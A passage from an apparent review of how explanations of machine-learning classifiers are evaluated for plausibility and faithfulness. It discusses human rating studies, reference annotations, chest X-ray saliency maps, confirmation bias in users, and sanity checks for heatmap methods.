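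People may not want the smallest change either. In user studies by Förster and colleagues that the survey describes, participants rated counterfactuals with two or three changed features much higher than those with one. Only 25 of the 100 surveyed papers that proposed a method tested it on people, and only seven compared it with a competing method in such a test. The survey's abstract gives the share of tested methods as 21%, which seems to be the same 25 divided by all 117 papers it covered.

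The proxies still help rule out bad counterfactuals. Keane and colleagues cite a finding that, for some methods, up to 36% of counterfactuals fall outside the range of the data. But good scores on the proxies are poor evidence that the remaining counterfactuals are good, particularly when the method was designed to optimise those scores. A method that searches for the nearest counterfactual will score well on nearness whatever users think. Dembinsky and colleagues connect this problem with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. Jeyasothy's evaluation of KICE has the same weakness, because it reported the two distances that KICE's formula minimises.

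### How common these scores are

Nauta and colleagues' review covers 361 papers published at twelve conferences from 2014 to 2020. Of these, 312 introduced an explanation method and 49 only applied or evaluated one. Among the 312, 58% (about 181) scored explanations numerically, and about 40% of those (73) measured exactly one property, often coherence. Across all 361 papers, the review lists 62 that compared explanations with an expected one, twice as many as used the most common test of faithfulness, which removes features in order of importance and measures how the output changes. User studies were less common than numerical scoring, appearing in 22% of the 312 papers, and fewer than a quarter of these studies involved experts in the subject.

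These scores remain popular. In a literature search that ended in January 2025, Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that proposed a way to score explanations, and sorted the proposals into 41 groups. The scores in the largest group, from 119 publications, compare explanations with a dataset in which the right answer is known. The review left out papers that only reused an existing score, so the count doesn't show how often researchers use such scores. Some scores in this group use artificial datasets designed so that the evaluator knows which features the classifier should rely on, and these can test faithfulness as well as coherence.

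Recent frameworks tend to put the two side by side, as Dhaini and colleagues did for text. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) propose a scorecard for medical devices that covers consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates such devices. They illustrated the scorecard with 150 artificial mammograms, half of which had one lesion at a known location. They drew a box around each heatmap's peak and measured how much it overlapped with a box around the lesion. They tried two heatmap methods, and the boxes from Ablation CAM overlapped much more than those from Eigen CAM, which shows broader patterns of activity in the network.

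*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) reports that when language models explain their own answers, most studies of plausibility either ask people to rate the explanation or compare it with one that a person wrote.

### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

Medicine has some of the best references because radiologists can outline disease on an image. In 2022 Saporta and colleagues published a benchmark based on chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Radiologists outlined each finding, such as fluid around the lungs, and other radiologists marked the point they considered most representative of it. The share of these points that fell inside the outlines gives a human standard for judging a classifier's heatmaps.

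In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) applied the benchmark to a convolutional network and a vision transformer. They trained both on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on other NIH images and on images from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. They made the heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which weights the image features in one of the network's last layers by their effect on the score for a finding.

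| Test set | Findings | Convolutional network | Transformer | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, with human benchmark | 520 | 0.575 | 0.381 | 0.888 |
| Stanford, all outlined findings | 827 | 0.541 | 0.368 | |
| NIH | 191 | 0.487 | 0.188 | |
| Hanoi | 1,243 | 0.327 | 0.224 | |

The radiologists missed the reference region about 11% of the time, so a heatmap with a hit rate of 0.9 would be as good as an expert. The convolutional network's heatmaps did much worse, but not on every finding. They hit 96% of enlarged hearts at the NIH and only 5% of thickened lung linings in Hanoi. Part of this gap may come from the resolution of Grad-CAM, which produces a 10 by 10 grid for this network. That is coarse for a thin strip at the edge of a lung.

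The transformer's low scores may reflect a weakness in Grad-CAM more than in the transformer, since Chapagai and colleagues found that Grad-CAM works poorly for that model. They can rule out one kind of fault for the convolutional network, because before Grad-CAM discards the negative values, the heatmap adds up exactly to the network's score for the finding, apart from a constant. The heatmap is therefore a rearrangement of the numbers behind the decision, so a peak outside the area where the radiologists saw disease suggests that the network's strongest evidence came from elsewhere.

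They then asked whether coherent heatmaps could warn a hospital about wrong decisions. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the classifiers flagged were false alarms, depending on the classifier and the site. The hit rate is no use for detecting them, because a false alarm has no disease to outline. Chapagai and colleagues instead measured how far the heatmap concentrates on the chest:

E = share of the heatmap's total inside the chest / share of the image that the chest covers.

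If the chest covers 60% of the film and contains 96% of the heatmap, E is 1.6. A heatmap spread evenly over the film gives 1. Hardly anyone would dispute using the chest as the reference, since evidence of lung disease should be there. A program can also locate the chest without a radiologist.

For the convolutional network, the typical value was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct flags and false alarms. The next table gives the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag scores higher than a randomly chosen false alarm, so 0.5 is chance level. Confidence is the distance between the classifier's output and its threshold for flagging a finding.

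| Site | E | Classifier's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

In Hanoi, 56.6% of this network's flags were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence would have reduced that to 42.1%, and keeping the half with the highest E, to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting by E would have raised the share of false alarms from 63.6% to 64.8%. Combining E with confidence didn't help either. In Hanoi the combination did worse than confidence alone, because it was fitted to the NIH data, where a high E went with slightly more false alarms.

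Chapagai and colleagues' explanation is that a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for the disease, which lies in the chest just as it does for a real case. They think the better result in Hanoi mostly reflects which findings the network flagged there. The standard was also too easy to meet to separate good decisions from bad ones, since fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's flags had an E below 1. A stricter reference might do better, but it would have to include the expected location of the evidence for each finding on an X-ray that no radiologist has read. Chapagai and colleagues didn't test whether radiologists who look at the heatmaps notice more than E captures.

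### Another method as the reference

When nobody has annotated the data, some researchers compare a new method's explanations with those of an established method. Nauta and colleagues list ten papers that did this and classify the comparison as a measure of coherence. The background knowledge here is the research community's trust in the established method.

The X-ray study gives a reason to be careful. Chapagai and colleagues also calculated E from LIME and SHAP explanations and checked how well the values from different methods correlated:

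| | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and SHAP | 0.66 to 0.79 | 0.08 to 0.22 |
| LIME and SHAP | 0.06 to 0.45 | 0.51 to 0.62 |
| Grad-CAM and LIME | 0.06 to 0.45 | 0.08 to 0.22 |

Each range covers several comparisons, and when two pairs of methods have the same range, it covers the comparisons for both pairs. LIME differs from the other methods on the first classifier, and Grad-CAM differs from them on the second. A researcher who used SHAP as the reference would therefore approve of Grad-CAM for the first classifier and reject it for the second. Two methods can also agree because they share a flaw, for instance if both hide parts of an image by painting them black and the classifier reacts to the black patches.

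### What the reference stands for

The same score can mean different things depending on how the reference was made. Lago and colleagues define plausibility as agreement with a human explanation, but the reference in their mammogram test is the place where a program inserted a lesion. That location is exact, but no person gave it as an explanation. The difference hardly matters for a small lesion, because radiologists report it mostly because of what they see at that spot. It matters more for an enlarged heart, because radiologists compare the heart's width with the chest's, and an outline of the heart leaves out half of that comparison.

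References also usually justify the true label, while the explanation is for the label the classifier predicted. Dhaini and colleagues cite a review that their classifier mislabeled, "A masterpiece of how not to make a movie". An annotator justifying the negative label might mark "how not to make a movie". If the classifier labeled the review positive because of the word "masterpiece", a faithful explanation would highlight that word and get a token F1 of zero. An explanation that highlighted the annotator's words would score 1 but hide the classifier's mistake.

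Evaluators can avoid this by scoring only the correct predictions, but then they learn nothing about the errors, where users may need explanations most. A better solution is to collect a reference for each label, as Yang and colleagues did. That at least doubles the work, and some of the references will be strange, since annotators have to justify verdicts they consider wrong.

Even for a correct prediction, there may be several good reasons. Suppose one annotator marks "acting" and "superb" in the invented review, another marks "ending", "moved" and "me", and the explanation chooses "acting" and "superb":

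| Reference | Token F1 |
|---|---|
| First annotator | 1 |
| Second annotator | 0 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 |
| All the words that either marked | 0.57 |
| Whichever annotator matches best | 1 |

Both annotators are right, and either reason would be enough to call the review positive. Taking the best match is the fairest choice here, since it accepts any reason a person gave. But high scores become easier to get as the number of annotators grows, so results from datasets with different numbers of annotators aren't comparable.

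Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a single reference is least suitable for subjective tasks. In hate speech detection, for example, people with different backgrounds and values may disagree about whether a post is hateful and why. The researchers recommend that evaluators accept several valid explanations and have domain experts check the scoring. When people disagree about the label itself, the accepted explanations will include reasons for opposite labels, so the evaluator has to record which label each reason supports.

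Even with these remedies, the reference does not show why the classifier made its decision. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that there is no guarantee that people and models reason alike. If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them, an accurate explanation of its decisions will score badly however many annotators mark the wolf.

Who wrote the reference also matters. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that technical language may convince a layperson even when a doctor would recognise a mistake in it. Similarly, a bank that scores its explanations against loan officers' reasons would learn how well they suit loan officers, but applicants might still find them baffling.

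## What people's plausibility judgments measure

Researchers can also ask people how plausible an explanation is, without comparing it to a reference. People can then accept a good reason that no annotator thought of. But a rating is a poor measurement if another person would give a different one, or if the same person would change it after reading a few more sentences. It should also predict something that matters, such as whether the explanation leads to better decisions.

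### Fifty film reviews and five annotators

In *UNIREX*, Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) present a way to train a text classifier together with its explanations. To test the explanations on people, they took 50 film-review excerpts and highlighted the words that each of four methods gave as the reason for its classifier's verdict. A fifth version highlighted words that human annotators had marked in advance. Every version had the same number of highlighted words. Five people guessed whether the classifier had called each excerpt positive or negative, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. In a second test, five people also saw the verdict and rated from 1 to 5 how well the highlighted words fitted it.

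Chan and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is the share of pairs of annotators who gave the same answer, and Pₑ is the share to expect if everyone had answered at random in the same overall proportions. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. Kappa was 0.25 for the guesses, 0.13 for confidence and 0.16 for fit. If the two verdicts were equally common, a kappa of 0.25 means that about 62% of pairs agreed. Five people who split four to one agree in six of their ten pairs, so this is roughly the agreement to expect if one annotator had dissented on every excerpt.

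Fleiss' kappa understates agreement on fit because it ignores the order of the scale. It treats a 4 and a 5 as just as much of a disagreement as a 1 and a 5. Even so, one annotator's rating is a poor predictor of another's.

Annotators may disagree because they are careless or unsure what the question means, or because they hold different beliefs. Two loan officers who disagree about venture loans ought to disagree about the explanation "your venture purpose raised your risk", and a kappa near zero would then accurately reflect their views. Different beliefs are a less likely cause of low agreement on film reviews, where fluent readers mostly agree on what the words mean. A study can distinguish the two causes by asking the same people some of the questions twice, since careless or unsure annotators might change their answers, while annotators with different beliefs would each repeat theirs.

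If the cause is noise, averaging helps. A standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters when a single rater has reliability r:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If we treat the kappa of 0.16 as r, which is only roughly right, the average of five raters' judgments has a reliability of 0.49, and reaching 0.8 would take 21 raters. If raters disagree because their beliefs differ, adding more of them still makes the average more stable, but that average may not match any one rater's opinion.

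The averages in Chan and colleagues' study do at least follow a pattern:

| Highlighted words | Verdict guessed correctly | Confidence (1–4) | Fit (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 3.02 | |
| Annotators' own | 81.2% | 2.88 | 4.00 |
| UNIREX, learned selection | 83.6% | 2.77 | 3.96 |
| SGT+P | 80.8% | 2.34 | 3.64 |
| UNIREX, attribution scores | 72.0% | 2.00 | 3.26 |
| A2R+P | 41.2% | 2.83 | 2.97 |

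A guess counts as correct in the first two rows if it matches the true verdict, and in the other rows if it matches the classifier's verdict. Ranking the five kinds of highlighting by fit gives almost the same order as ranking them by correct guesses, with a rank correlation of 0.9. So the average rating seems to predict whether people can tell what the classifier decided.

Both columns may mostly reflect how often each classifier was right, though. A2R+P chose words that overlapped well with the annotators' markings, but its classifier often gave the wrong verdict. People read sensible words, guessed that the classifier had given the sensible verdict, and were wrong more than half the time. They were also more confident in these guesses than in those for the other three methods. Highlighting didn't help people find the true verdict either, since they did better with no words highlighted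 (92%) than with the annotators' own words highlighted (81%). Perhaps people who see highlights start looking for signs that the classifier went wrong.

### Arguments that move the rating

Palta, Rankel and colleagues (2026), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested how easily plausibility judgments change. They collected 3,000 ratings from people who judged answers to everyday questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. For the answer "bedroom", some participants read an argument in favor (a bedroom is quiet and private), some read one against (many people share a bedroom), and some read both. A language model wrote the arguments, which described circumstances that might or might not apply to the person in the question but gave no new evidence about that person.

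An earlier version of the paper, *Everything is Plausible* (Palta, Rankel and colleagues, 2025), gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). People rated the right answer and one wrong answer to each of 100 questions, half about social situations and half about general knowledge.

| | No argument | For | Against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social, right answer | 4.10 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
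| Social, wrong answer | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| General, right answer | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| General, wrong answer | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

Ratings differed by 0.6 to 1.1 points depending on whether people read the argument for an answer or the one against it, which is about the gap between "plausible" and "likely". Oddly, right answers were rated lower with an argument for them than with no argument at all. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending something obvious as merely plausible undersells it. But the ratings without an argument came from different people in an earlier study, who may have been more generous. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between arguments for and against.

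The arguments also made people worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the social questions, the gap between their ratings was 1.76 points without an argument. It fell to 1.03 with an argument for each answer, 0.87 with an argument against, and 0.97 with both. The arguments also swayed seventeen language models, which gave another 13,600 ratings. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that plausible explanations sway language models that judge answers about images.

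These were answers to questions, but the same problem applies to explanations of a classifier. Suppose an applicant with no opinion about renters reads that renting raised their risk because renters move more often, and rates this as highly plausible. The rating reflects agreement with a belief that the explanation itself supplied. To measure coherence with prior beliefs, researchers have to record those beliefs before they show the explanation.

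Some studies record people's beliefs for other reasons. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai et al. (2023) asked about 40 people per condition to judge 20 film reviews with the help of a classifier. In two of the conditions, participants first gave their own input, which trained a small model of each person's beliefs. The system used this model to choose which parts of the classifier's explanation to show. The same record could serve as the standard for judging whether an explanation fits a person's beliefs.

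### What people keep from an explanation

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, recorded beliefs both before and after a pricing task. They asked 153 German property experts how much a flat's city, a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district add to its price per square metre. The experts answered with sliders and rated their confidence. They then priced eight flats. One group had no help, one saw a model's predictions, and one saw the predictions with SHAP scores for the three attributes. Afterwards everyone set the sliders again.

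The experts who saw SHAP scores changed their beliefs by an average of €299 per attribute. The other two groups each changed theirs by about €165, so predictions without an explanation had no measurable effect on beliefs.

Bauer and colleagues then estimated how much weight the scores had in the experts' later beliefs. They counted a score as confirming a belief if both had the same sign, which happened about half the time.

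| Experts' confidence in the earlier belief | Score contradicts it | Score confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Low | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| High | 0.15 | 0.45 |

A weight of 0.47 means that when the score was €100 higher, the later belief was €47 higher. For unconfident experts, the difference between the columns could be due to chance. Confident experts gave a confirming score three times the weight of a contradicting one. They learned from confirming scores about as readily as unconfident experts did, and differed mainly in giving contradicting scores less weight.

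Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias, arguing that a rational observer would give a score the same weight whether it confirmed or contradicted their beliefs. This holds only if the observer already knows how reliable the scores are. A real estate agent with twenty years' experience who reads that balconies lower prices could reasonably conclude that the system is faulty. The experiment can't distinguish this reaction from bias because it doesn't establish which of the experts' beliefs were well founded.

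Their other experiment makes bias more likely, because participants' beliefs had little basis. In an investment game, 607 laypeople saw ten traits of a borrower, such as patience, competitiveness and agreeableness, and decided whether to risk ten units of money. They doubled the money if the borrower repaid and lost it otherwise. The researchers had chosen unintuitive traits so that nobody would start with strong views. Participants decided on ten borrowers alone, then on twenty with a classifier's predictions, and finally on the first ten again, alone. A comparison group saw the predictions without explanations, while the other participants also saw LIME scores.

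Without help, participants relied most on agreeableness, although LIME scores indicated that it hardly mattered to the classifier. They gave it 45% less weight while the scores were on the screen, but returned to their earlier weighting once the scores were removed. For competitiveness and patience, the scores matched what participants had already assumed, and the changes in weight lasted. In the final round, participants gave competitiveness about two and a half times its original weight.

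Learning from the explanations made them worse investors. The table gives the share of decisions that earned the most money:

| | Before | With the classifier | Afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Predictions and LIME scores | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

Most of the harm was in decisions about the most competitive borrowers. When the classifier predicted that such a borrower would repay, participants with LIME scores refused to invest 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for participants without them. The scores showed that competitiveness counted against the borrower, as participants had suspected. But the classifier had already accounted for competitiveness when it predicted repayment, so participants were counting the same trait twice. A loan officer could make this mistake even with a perfectly faithful explanation that agrees with everything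 the officer believes.

The property experts applied their new beliefs to another city. In the last task, they priced a flat without help in Chemnitz, a smaller city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. For a district with few Green voters, those who had seen SHAP scores for Frankfurt and Cologne estimated €3,140 per square metre on average, while those who had seen only predictions estimated €5,141. For a district with many Green voters, the averages were €6,092 with SHAP scores and €4,600 with only predictions. Those who had seen the scores evidently took them as facts about housing in general rather than about one model's estimates for two cities.

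Explanations that clash with beliefs can do harm too. In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) report a field experiment at a public employment service, where counsellors used a model that predicts who will stay unemployed for a long time. Counsellors made worse decisions when the explanation showed a feature they held a conflicting belief about. Wan and colleagues argue that the conflict draws attention to that feature and away from others that matter. Disagreement may have led the counsellors to overweight a feature, as agreement did for people in Bauer and colleagues' game. Plausibility ratings alone would not have revealed either problem.

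### Plausibility as evidence of accuracy

People also use an explanation's plausibility to judge the classifier behind it. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*. They showed people 40 pictures of cats and dogs with labels that supposedly came from a classifier, though none was used. Either two or twelve of the labels were wrong, for an accuracy of 95% or 70%. Some participants saw only the labels. Others also saw regions that the researchers had highlighted by hand, covering either telling features such as ears and snouts or background and nondescript patches of fur.

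The researchers first tested the drawings on 14 people. They revised or dropped any drawing for which fewer than 80% of the ratings matched the intended one, counting neutral ratings as mismatches. This makes it fairly certain that the two sets differed in plausibility. There was no classifier for the drawings to describe, so neither set could be more faithful than the other.

People who saw the weak explanations underestimated the accuracy they had just observed. Their estimates are more defensible as forecasts of how the classifier would do on new pictures than as reports of what they had seen. A real classifier that recognised dogs by the trees behind them would probably do worse on pictures taken indoors, and someone who noticed this would be right to expect lower accuracy in future. The experiment doesn't show whether participants reasoned this way or just disliked the highlights.

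Poor explanations can lead people to reject good advice. In an experiment on recognising activities in videos, reported in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), people who saw poor explanations relied on the system less and tended to disagree with it even when it was right. The explanations did not significantly change how accurate people thought the system was, so measuring only perceived accuracy would have missed the harm.

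*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports that explanations lowered trust in the best of three classifiers, which was 97% accurate, even when they described the classifier well. The proposed reason is that people expect a computer to reason as they do, and the explanation shows them that it doesn't. This fits the theory of Yang and colleagues, in which people compare an explanation with the one they would have given. No explanation changed trust in the worst classifier, which was 3% accurate. Plausibility seems to matter less when people can see that the answers are wrong.

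It counts for more when they can't, as in an experiment by Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*. They built a classifier that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam with a single rule that Black men fail and everybody else passes. It is right 93.7% of the time, while a rule that passed everyone would be right 94.8% of the time. They showed 83 people its predictions for eight graduates. One group saw the graduate's profile and the prediction, a second also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw all of this plus charts of the graduate's grades and test scores and short profiles of similar graduates. The information given to each group was true but didn't reveal the rule.

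The group with the most material agreed with 82.6% of the classifier's predictions, while the other two groups averaged 69.5%. It also agreed with wrong predictions more often than they did. Its trust scores averaged 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the group with the least material. In the group with the least material, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and the extra material made such comments rarer.

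Correll and colleagues varied how much information people saw, not how well it fit their beliefs, so the amount alone may have impressed people. But nearly everyone also believes that good grades help people pass exams, so a person who sees charts of a graduate's grades next to a prediction of "pass" will assume that the classifier used them. One participant, a law student, criticised the classifier for relying on test scores and class rank, which it ignored. The explanation did not state that the classifier used them, so even a careful check of its statements against the classifier would have found nothing false.

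### Accepting more answers and judging them better

An explanation that makes people accept more answers will improve their accuracy whenever most of the answers are right. To find out whether it improves their judgment, researchers have to include enough wrong answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, made half the answers wrong. They showed high-school graduates a language model's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants could follow the problems but mostly could not solve them. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

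The groups differed in what accompanied the answer. The share of wrong answers that people accepted follows from the other results, since half the answers were wrong:

| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Judged correctly | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% | 0.19 |
| An argument that it is right | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% | 0.46 |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% | 0.54 |
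| The model's full reasoning text | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% | 0.58 |
| A summary of that text | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% | 0.32 |

The last column, worked out here from the first two, is a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(accepted when right) − z(accepted when wrong),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. It is zero for people who can't tell right answers from wrong ones, however many they accept.

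The argument for the answer made people accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones. Arguments on both sides made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided version helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The evidence for this is weaker than they suggest, because people shown the full reasoning text judged as large a share of answers correctly and had a slightly higher d′. Each group also made only about 190 usable judgments, so differences of less than ten percentage points in that share could easily be due to chance.

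Their measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong, has a different problem. It was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw no explanation, compared with 43.9% for people who read the one-sided argument. By this measure every kind of explanation helped, even though people who read the one-sided argument accepted more wrong answers than people who saw no explanation. This is a good reason to report the acceptance of right and wrong answers separately.

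Conversely, people can perform better while their ratings stay the same. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, had people feed imaginary aliens in an online game. Players chose up to six leaves from each of five plants, but only three of the plants affected whether the herd grew or shrank. After every second round, players saw a counterfactual for each of their last two choices, a diet that would have worked better. One group saw the smallest change that would have helped, while the other saw only diets that appeared in the model's training data, which Kuhl and colleagues call plausible.

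They expected the second group to learn more, but the first group had larger herds by the end of the twelve rounds, with a clear difference in the last two. The groups rated the helpfulness of the feedback almost identically, averaging 3.70 and 3.64 out of 5. Someone relying only on these ratings would have concluded that it doesn't matter which kind of counterfactual people get.

This study doesn't test coherence with prior beliefs, because nobody has beliefs about what aliens eat. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that players may have found the smaller changes more plausible because those changes were closer to what the players had just done. This is a guess, since they didn't ask players how plausible the counterfactuals were. Smaller changes may instead be easier to learn from.

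There are also two reasons for caution about the result itself. First, Kuhl and colleagues excluded 26 of the 100 players for inattention, 10 from the group with the smallest changes and 16 from the other. If the exclusions removed different kinds of players from each group, that could account for part of the difference. Second, when players had to name the plants that mattered, the group that had seen training-data diets did better than chance but the group with the larger herds did not, so a player can evidently get good at a task without being able to explain why.

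### How to run a rating study

Suppose the bank that received the $92,000 loan application wants to know whether people find its explanations plausible, and whether that matters. Before showing any explanations, it should ask participants whether each feature raises or lowers the risk of default, and how sure they are. These questions may make people think harder about the features or defend their answers, so a smaller group should skip them. If that group gives similar ratings, the questions had little effect on the ratings.

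The study also has to vary coherence and faithfulness separately. With the attribution scores for this loan, and a participant who believes that venture loans are risky and a high income is good, the bank could use these explanations:

| | Fits the participant's beliefs | Clashes with them |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | "The size of the loan raised the risk" | "The venture purpose lowered the risk" |
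| Unfaithful | "The venture purpose raised the risk" | "The income of $92,000 raised the risk" |

For someone who thinks venture loans are safe, the two explanations about the loan's purpose switch columns, so the bank needs to know each person's beliefs, not the general consensus. If ratings differ between the columns but not between the rows, they measure only coherence. Participants can't tell from a single explanation which row it belongs to, so they should also see the classifier's decisions on other applications.

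The question "Is this explanation plausible?" is too vague. Participants may take it to ask whether venture loans really are risky, whether the classifier probably works this way, or whether the text reads well, so the bank should ask about each separately. It should also test what participants can do, for instance by changing the loan amount on an application, asking what the classifier would now decide, and paying a small amount for each correct answer. Another group should do the same task without an explanation, since Chan and colleagues' readers did best without one. The classifier's decision should be wrong in about half of the cases shown, and the bank should report the results for those cases separately.

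Five raters per explanation are too few unless they agree much better than Chan and colleagues' annotators did. With similar agreement, the bank would need about twenty. It should choose a measure of agreement that accounts for the order of the scale's ratings, and repeat some questions a week later to see how much of the disagreement is noise. It should also set its sample size and its rules for excluding inattentive participants in advance, as Kuhl and colleagues did, and report the results both with and without the excluded participants.

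The last round should have no classifier and no explanations, as in Bauer and colleagues' game. Participants would judge some of the first applications again and restate their beliefs about each feature. If they think venture loans are safer than they did at the start, they have treated a score for one applicant as a fact about borrowers in general.

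## Whether a coherent explanation is more likely to be true of the classifier

People who trust an explanation because it makes sense are usually relying on a short argument:

1. The explanation fits what we know about the world.
2. The classifier has learned how the world works.
3. Therefore, the explanation probably describes the classifier.

For example, large loans are hard to repay, and a classifier that is right 94% of the time must have learned this. The explanation "the size of the loan raised your risk" is therefore probably true of its decision.

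Anyone who knows about lending can check whether the explanation fits the world. The claim that the classifier has learned how the world works is harder to support, because this is often what the explanation was meant to check. A lender who already knew that the classifier had sound reasons would have little need to ask for them. Accuracy is only partial evidence of this. It shows that the classifier found regularities that hold in the test data, but these may be unknown to people and may not hold elsewhere.

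Even a classifier that relies on sensible factors may not rely on the one that the explanation gives. The explanation "Your past default raised your risk" is sensible, but past defaults have little influence of their own in Pratama and Tseng's classifier, because the loan grade already reflects them.

### How much coherence is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule shows what the argument needs. Let f be the probability, before anyone reads the explanation, that it is faithful. Let h be the probability that a faithful explanation of this classifier would be coherent, and u the probability that an unfaithful one would be. Then

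P(faithful, given that it is coherent) = f h / (f h + (1 − f) u).

Coherence makes faithfulness more likely only if h is greater than u. The value of h depends on the classifier, and is high if people would recognise its reasons as good ones. The value of u depends mostly on the explanation method, and is high if the method's mistakes look sensible. The table uses invented values, with f at 0.5:

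| Classifier's reasons | Method's mistakes | h | u | Faithful, if coherent | Faithful, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | look random | 0.9 | 0.2 | 82% | 11% |
| Familiar | look sensible | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% |
| Strange | look random | 0.1 | 0.2 | 33% | 53% |
| Strange | look sensible | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 90% |

Coherence is good evidence that an explanation is true when the classifier's reasons are familiar and the explanation method's mistakes are random. If the classifier's reasons are usually strange and the method's mistakes look sensible, a coherent explanation is probably false. The share of coherent explanations is 55% in one case and 50% in the other, so counting them would hardly help anyone tell which case they were in. They need to find out about the classifier and the method in some other way.

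### A wolf classifier that looked for snow

In *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately built a classifier that made decisions for a strange reason. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to call an animal a wolf if there was snow in the picture. When it mistook a husky in snow for a wolf, LIME's explanation highlighted the snow and left out the dog.

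This accurate explanation would get an IoU of zero against an annotator's outline of the animal, while a heatmap that falsely highlighted the husky's muzzle would score well.

The classifier's accuracy didn't reveal the problem. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of its decisions, eight of them correct, to 27 students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier before seeing explanations of its decisions, and only three did afterward. The number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. The classifier had learned a regularity that held in its training photographs, but training on them couldn't guarantee that it would hold elsewhere.

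### Heatmaps that hardly depend on the network

The other quantity in the formula, u, can be high because a method produces sensible pictures regardless of what the classifier has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested several heatmap methods for this by replacing a trained image classifier's learned parameters with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that reflects the network's reasons should change too.

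Heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the classifier's upper layers. (A gradient heatmap shows how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly.) But heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed much the same. Adebayo and colleagues also found that the heatmaps looked like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and has no access to the classifier.

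Outlines are convincing because most photographs in these datasets show one object, and people expect the evidence to lie along its outline. A viewer who sees a bird's contours in a heatmap may conclude that the network recognises birds by their shape, but an edge detector would give the same impression even if the network recognised nothing. For such methods h and u are nearly equal, so coherence provides almost no evidence that an explanation is true of the classifier. A method that passes the test can still be unfaithful, since its heatmaps can change with the network's parameters yet misrepresent their effect.

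### Whether accurate classifiers use the features people use

The wolf classifier was built to fail, so it doesn't show how often ordinary classifiers make decisions for strange reasons. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared 84 image classifiers with people. The human data came mainly from ClickMe, an online game in which a player picks out the parts of a picture that matter for recognising the object, and a neural network has to name the object from those parts alone. Fel and colleagues made a gradient heatmap for each classifier and picture, and measured its rank correlation with the average of the players' choices. They divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between one half of the players and the other, so a score of 100% means that a classifier agrees with the players as well as the two halves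 agree with each other.

| Classifier | Correct on ImageNet | Match with people |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet33 | 63% | 22% |
| DenseNet121 | | 38% |
| ConvNext | 85.8% | 22% |

DenseNet121 matched the players' choices best, and among more accurate classifiers the match got worse as accuracy rose. ConvNext, the most accurate, did no better than BagNet33, which processes a picture only as a collection of small patches. The players mostly chose parts of the object, such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel, while the classifiers relied more on the surroundings. Fel and colleagues also applied a single average map, with most of its weight near the centre, to every picture, and only half of the classifiers matched the players' choices better than this map did.

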